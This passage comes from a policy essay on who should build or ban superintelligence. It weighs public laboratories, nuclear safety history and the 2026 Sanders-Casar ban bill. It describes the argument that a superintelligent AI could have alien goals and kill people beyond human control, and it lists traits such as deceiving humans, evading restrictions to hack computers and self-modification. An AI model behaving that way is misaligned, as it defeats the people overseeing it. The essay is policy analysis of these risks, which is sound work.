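Their point about correcting mistakes is stronger, but they grant that spreading control widely is a bad idea when one failure could do as much harm as everyone failing, as with a button that ends the world. Superintelligence may be such a case, which supports having very few developers but doesn't show that the state should be one of them. Feng's essay has a similar gap, because he explains why companies would abuse AI but not what would stop a state from doing the same.

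His forecast of oligarchy also depends on how long a company can stay ahead. If rivals and open-weight models keep catching up within months, competition will hold down prices and much of the gain will go to customers. The forecast looks much more plausible if self-improving AI gives one company a growing lead.

### Shaping the market

In Project Syndicate, the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Fausto Gernone propose an approach between regulation and ownership. They argue that governments should influence what companies build from the beginning instead of only restricting it afterwards. In return for funding AI, a government could demand a share of the profits, high labour standards and more openness.

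Their best example is the internet. The US defence research agency helped design it to carry everyone's data on equal terms, so anyone could invent a new use for it without asking permission. By contrast, AT&T, which had a private monopoly on telephones, persuaded regulators in 1955 to ban a device that reduced noise on telephone receivers. The satellite navigation system GPS began as a military project, and civilians got only a deliberately degraded signal until the Clinton administration improved their access.

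This approach works best when companies need what the government offers. Frontier developers raise tens of billions of dollars privately, so research grants would give officials little influence over them. Officials would have more influence if they offered access to public land, electricity or large government contracts. The internet is also a poor model for the most dangerous systems, because the openness that helped people build on it would let anyone copy a superintelligent model.

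### A single public laboratory

A government could also merge the leading projects into one public laboratory. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes an international laboratory to end the race to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else. A year later, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended trying to win the race to develop AI as capable as humans, through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

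In the race model, a single laboratory for the whole world has nobody to race against, but two national laboratories would still have each other. Suppose the United States and China each merged their companies into a national laboratory, cutting the number of competitors from five to two but raising their enmity from 0.5 to 1. The risk of disaster would fall from 60% to 50% if nobody knew anyone's capability, and stay at 67% if everyone knew everyone's. Most or all of the benefit of having fewer competitors would disappear because the remaining two hated losing to each other more.

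A public laboratory would give officials direct access to its models and let researchers from formerly rival companies share their safety work. But it would also give thieves a single target, and whoever controlled the laboratory would have exclusive access to its AI, which would make a coup easier.

### The safety record of state nuclear programmes

Early state nuclear programmes had no shareholders or customers, yet several took enormous risks. This suggests that profit is not the main cause of recklessness.

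In December 1949, American officials released radioactive iodine from the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington state to practise detecting Soviet plutonium production. They released several hundred times as much as escaped from Three Mile Island, a privately owned power station, in 1979. People living near Hanford did not learn about the release until 1986.

In September 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant, after its cooling failed. The authorities evacuated about 10,000 people but did not acknowledge the accident until 1989. Less than two weeks later, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in England. The British government was hurrying to make material for a hydrogen bomb before an expected ban on tests, and engineers had changed the fuel in ways that made a fire more likely. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suppressed the full report, partly to protect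 nuclear cooperation with the United States.

Commercial companies have been reckless too. In 2008, engineers working for TEPCO, the private owner of the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, estimated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. The company put off building better defences, and a tsunami caused three meltdowns in 2011.

The economist Catherine Hausman isolated the effect of profit better in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), which studied American nuclear plants whose owners had switched from selling electricity at regulated prices to selling it on the market. The stronger profit motive did not make the plants less safe, and some safety measures improved. A plant earns nothing while it is shut down after a fault, so its owners had a reason to prevent faults. However, the study covers ordinary faults, and profit is a much weaker protection against a disaster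 that costs more than the company is worth.

State ownership can also go very well. By its own count, the US Navy has run reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Soviet submarines had several fatal reactor accidents, though the Soviet state wasn't seeking profit either. Admiral Hyman Rickover led the American programme for over thirty years, set strict standards and interviewed its officers himself. A public laboratory can therefore be very safe, but its safety can depend heavily on one unusual leader.

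Military rivalry, secrecy and deadlines explain the nuclear accidents of 1957 better than profit does. A national AI laboratory racing against China would probably face all three. Any government that creates one should put a separate agency in charge of its safety. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974.

Feng is right that states have kept nuclear weapons out of private hands. But the Soviet Union, which looked strong and stable for most of its history, collapsed in 1991 while it had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

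### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, think neither companies nor governments should build superintelligence. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

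Their argument begins with how developers make AI, which is by adjusting billions of numbers until the system scores well in training. Developers don't write the system's goals into a program, and nobody can read its goals from the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a superintelligent system to have strange goals that only resemble what training rewarded. They compare this to human evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food and produced people who invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them.

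Such a system could kill people without hating them, because they would be in its way or made of materials it could use, and it would be too capable for them to stop. Researchers could test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and those methods would then have to work on the first system strong enough to do it.

Many researchers doubt that the goals would be so strange. Current models mostly do what people want, and developers may be able to use trustworthy AI to help align its successors. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour in a weak system is little evidence of what a much stronger one would do once nobody could correct it. Neither side can prove its case, since nobody has solved alignment for superintelligence, but a ban doesn't require certainty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* asks how governments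 should respond even if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%. It proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades, until proper protections exist.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should have more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight H100 chips would need about 9,900 years to do the 10²⁷ operations used to train a leading model today. However, if the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, it will fall by a factor of about 33,000 in ten years, and the same eight chips could then train a model as good as today's best in less than four months. A ban meant to last for decades would therefore have to restrict chips and also research into better algorithms, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to outlaw such research.

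### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it in Congress on 23 September. They want to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office.

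The bill would permanently ban two kinds of system. The first exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, as Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe five of them:

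- automating AI research or greatly accelerating it
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligent system. The penalties would be up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

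The pause would give companies a good reason to want the department to succeed, because they would have to wait while officials wrote the rules instead of carrying on as before, as most laws allow. But they would also press the department to finish quickly, and a president who disliked the pause could end it by staffing the department with people who would write weak rules.

Sen. Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but it was unlikely to pass Congress (Cappelletti, 2026). Even if the new Congress passed it, Trump could veto it.

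### Would a ban catch the right systems?

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The sponsors' press release described current models that can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and the bill lists both abilities as precursor traits. Because the bill would ban even possessing such a system, a company might have to delete models its customers rely on. The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

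Dangerous abilities are hard to separate from useful ones. In 2022, researchers at a small American company reported that they had changed the settings of a drug-discovery AI system to make it look for poisons. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Casar told reporters that he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, but a strict ban on systems that help design chemical weapons could also ban systems that help cure diseases.

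In an argument summarised in Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that laws often cover categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. He adds that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. This supports a broad definition, but not one that covers products millions of people already use. Congress could let the department approve systems that have a precursor trait, or limit the ban to the most dangerous activity. Casar suggested something similar in November when, according to Reason, he said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement might attract Republican support.

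### Could officials enforce it?

Losing the whole company is a much stronger threat than a fine. If a company worth $1.4 trillion could gain $2 billion by breaking the rule, its expected loss would exceed that gain as long as the chance of punishment was above about 0.14%.

Punishment for breaking a ban comes only after the offence. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies, although Chinese guidelines forbade it. A court sent him to prison for three years, which may have discouraged others. The first offence with superintelligence might cause an irreversible catastrophe, so officials would have to find large clusters of chips before anyone finished using them to build it.

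A ban should still be easier to enforce than a licensing system in one respect. An inspector would only have to show that a company was running a forbidden kind of project, not decide whether the result was safe.

### What would people lose?

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, calls a ban "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, and that many of the worst dangers are speculative.

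The disagreement over delay depends on how many deaths superintelligence would prevent and how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction. As a rough calculation, about 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence could prevent a third of those deaths, so that each year of delay would mean 20 million more deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 82 million of the 8.2 billion people alive today, which is about as many as would die because of a four-year delay. A delay that cut the risk from 10% to 2% could therefore last about 33 years before it led to more deaths than it prevented.

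The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would justify a much longer delay. It also leaves out the lives that less powerful AI could save in the meantime. But waiting helps little if researchers learn nothing in that time. The calculation supports a long pause much more clearly than a permanent ban, which would keep superintelligent AI from saving lives even after someone had found a safe method. Congress could repeal the ban then, but a law that stated the conditions for lifting it would be more reliable.

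### What if China carries on?

Castro also argues that China won't stop just because the United States does, so a ban would give Beijing an advantage without removing the danger. Sanders replies that President Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and that the United States and China could do the same for AI. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the American pause would take effect without them. Reagan, by contrast, kept American missiles in Europe until the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy its own.

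The AI researcher Gary Marcus wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. But he opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Some company leaders have taken a related position. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, reports that early in 2026 Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and that Dario Amodei favoured trying to slow down on similar terms.

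Campaigners are trying to get other countries to act at the same time as Britain. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere on laws similar to a proposed British ban. A British ban would do little about American or Chinese companies, but it would make it harder for them to move their research to Britain.

Congress could answer much of the objection by separating the bill's two parts. A short American pause could begin at once, and the permanent ban could wait until China had adopted a matching ban that inspectors could check.
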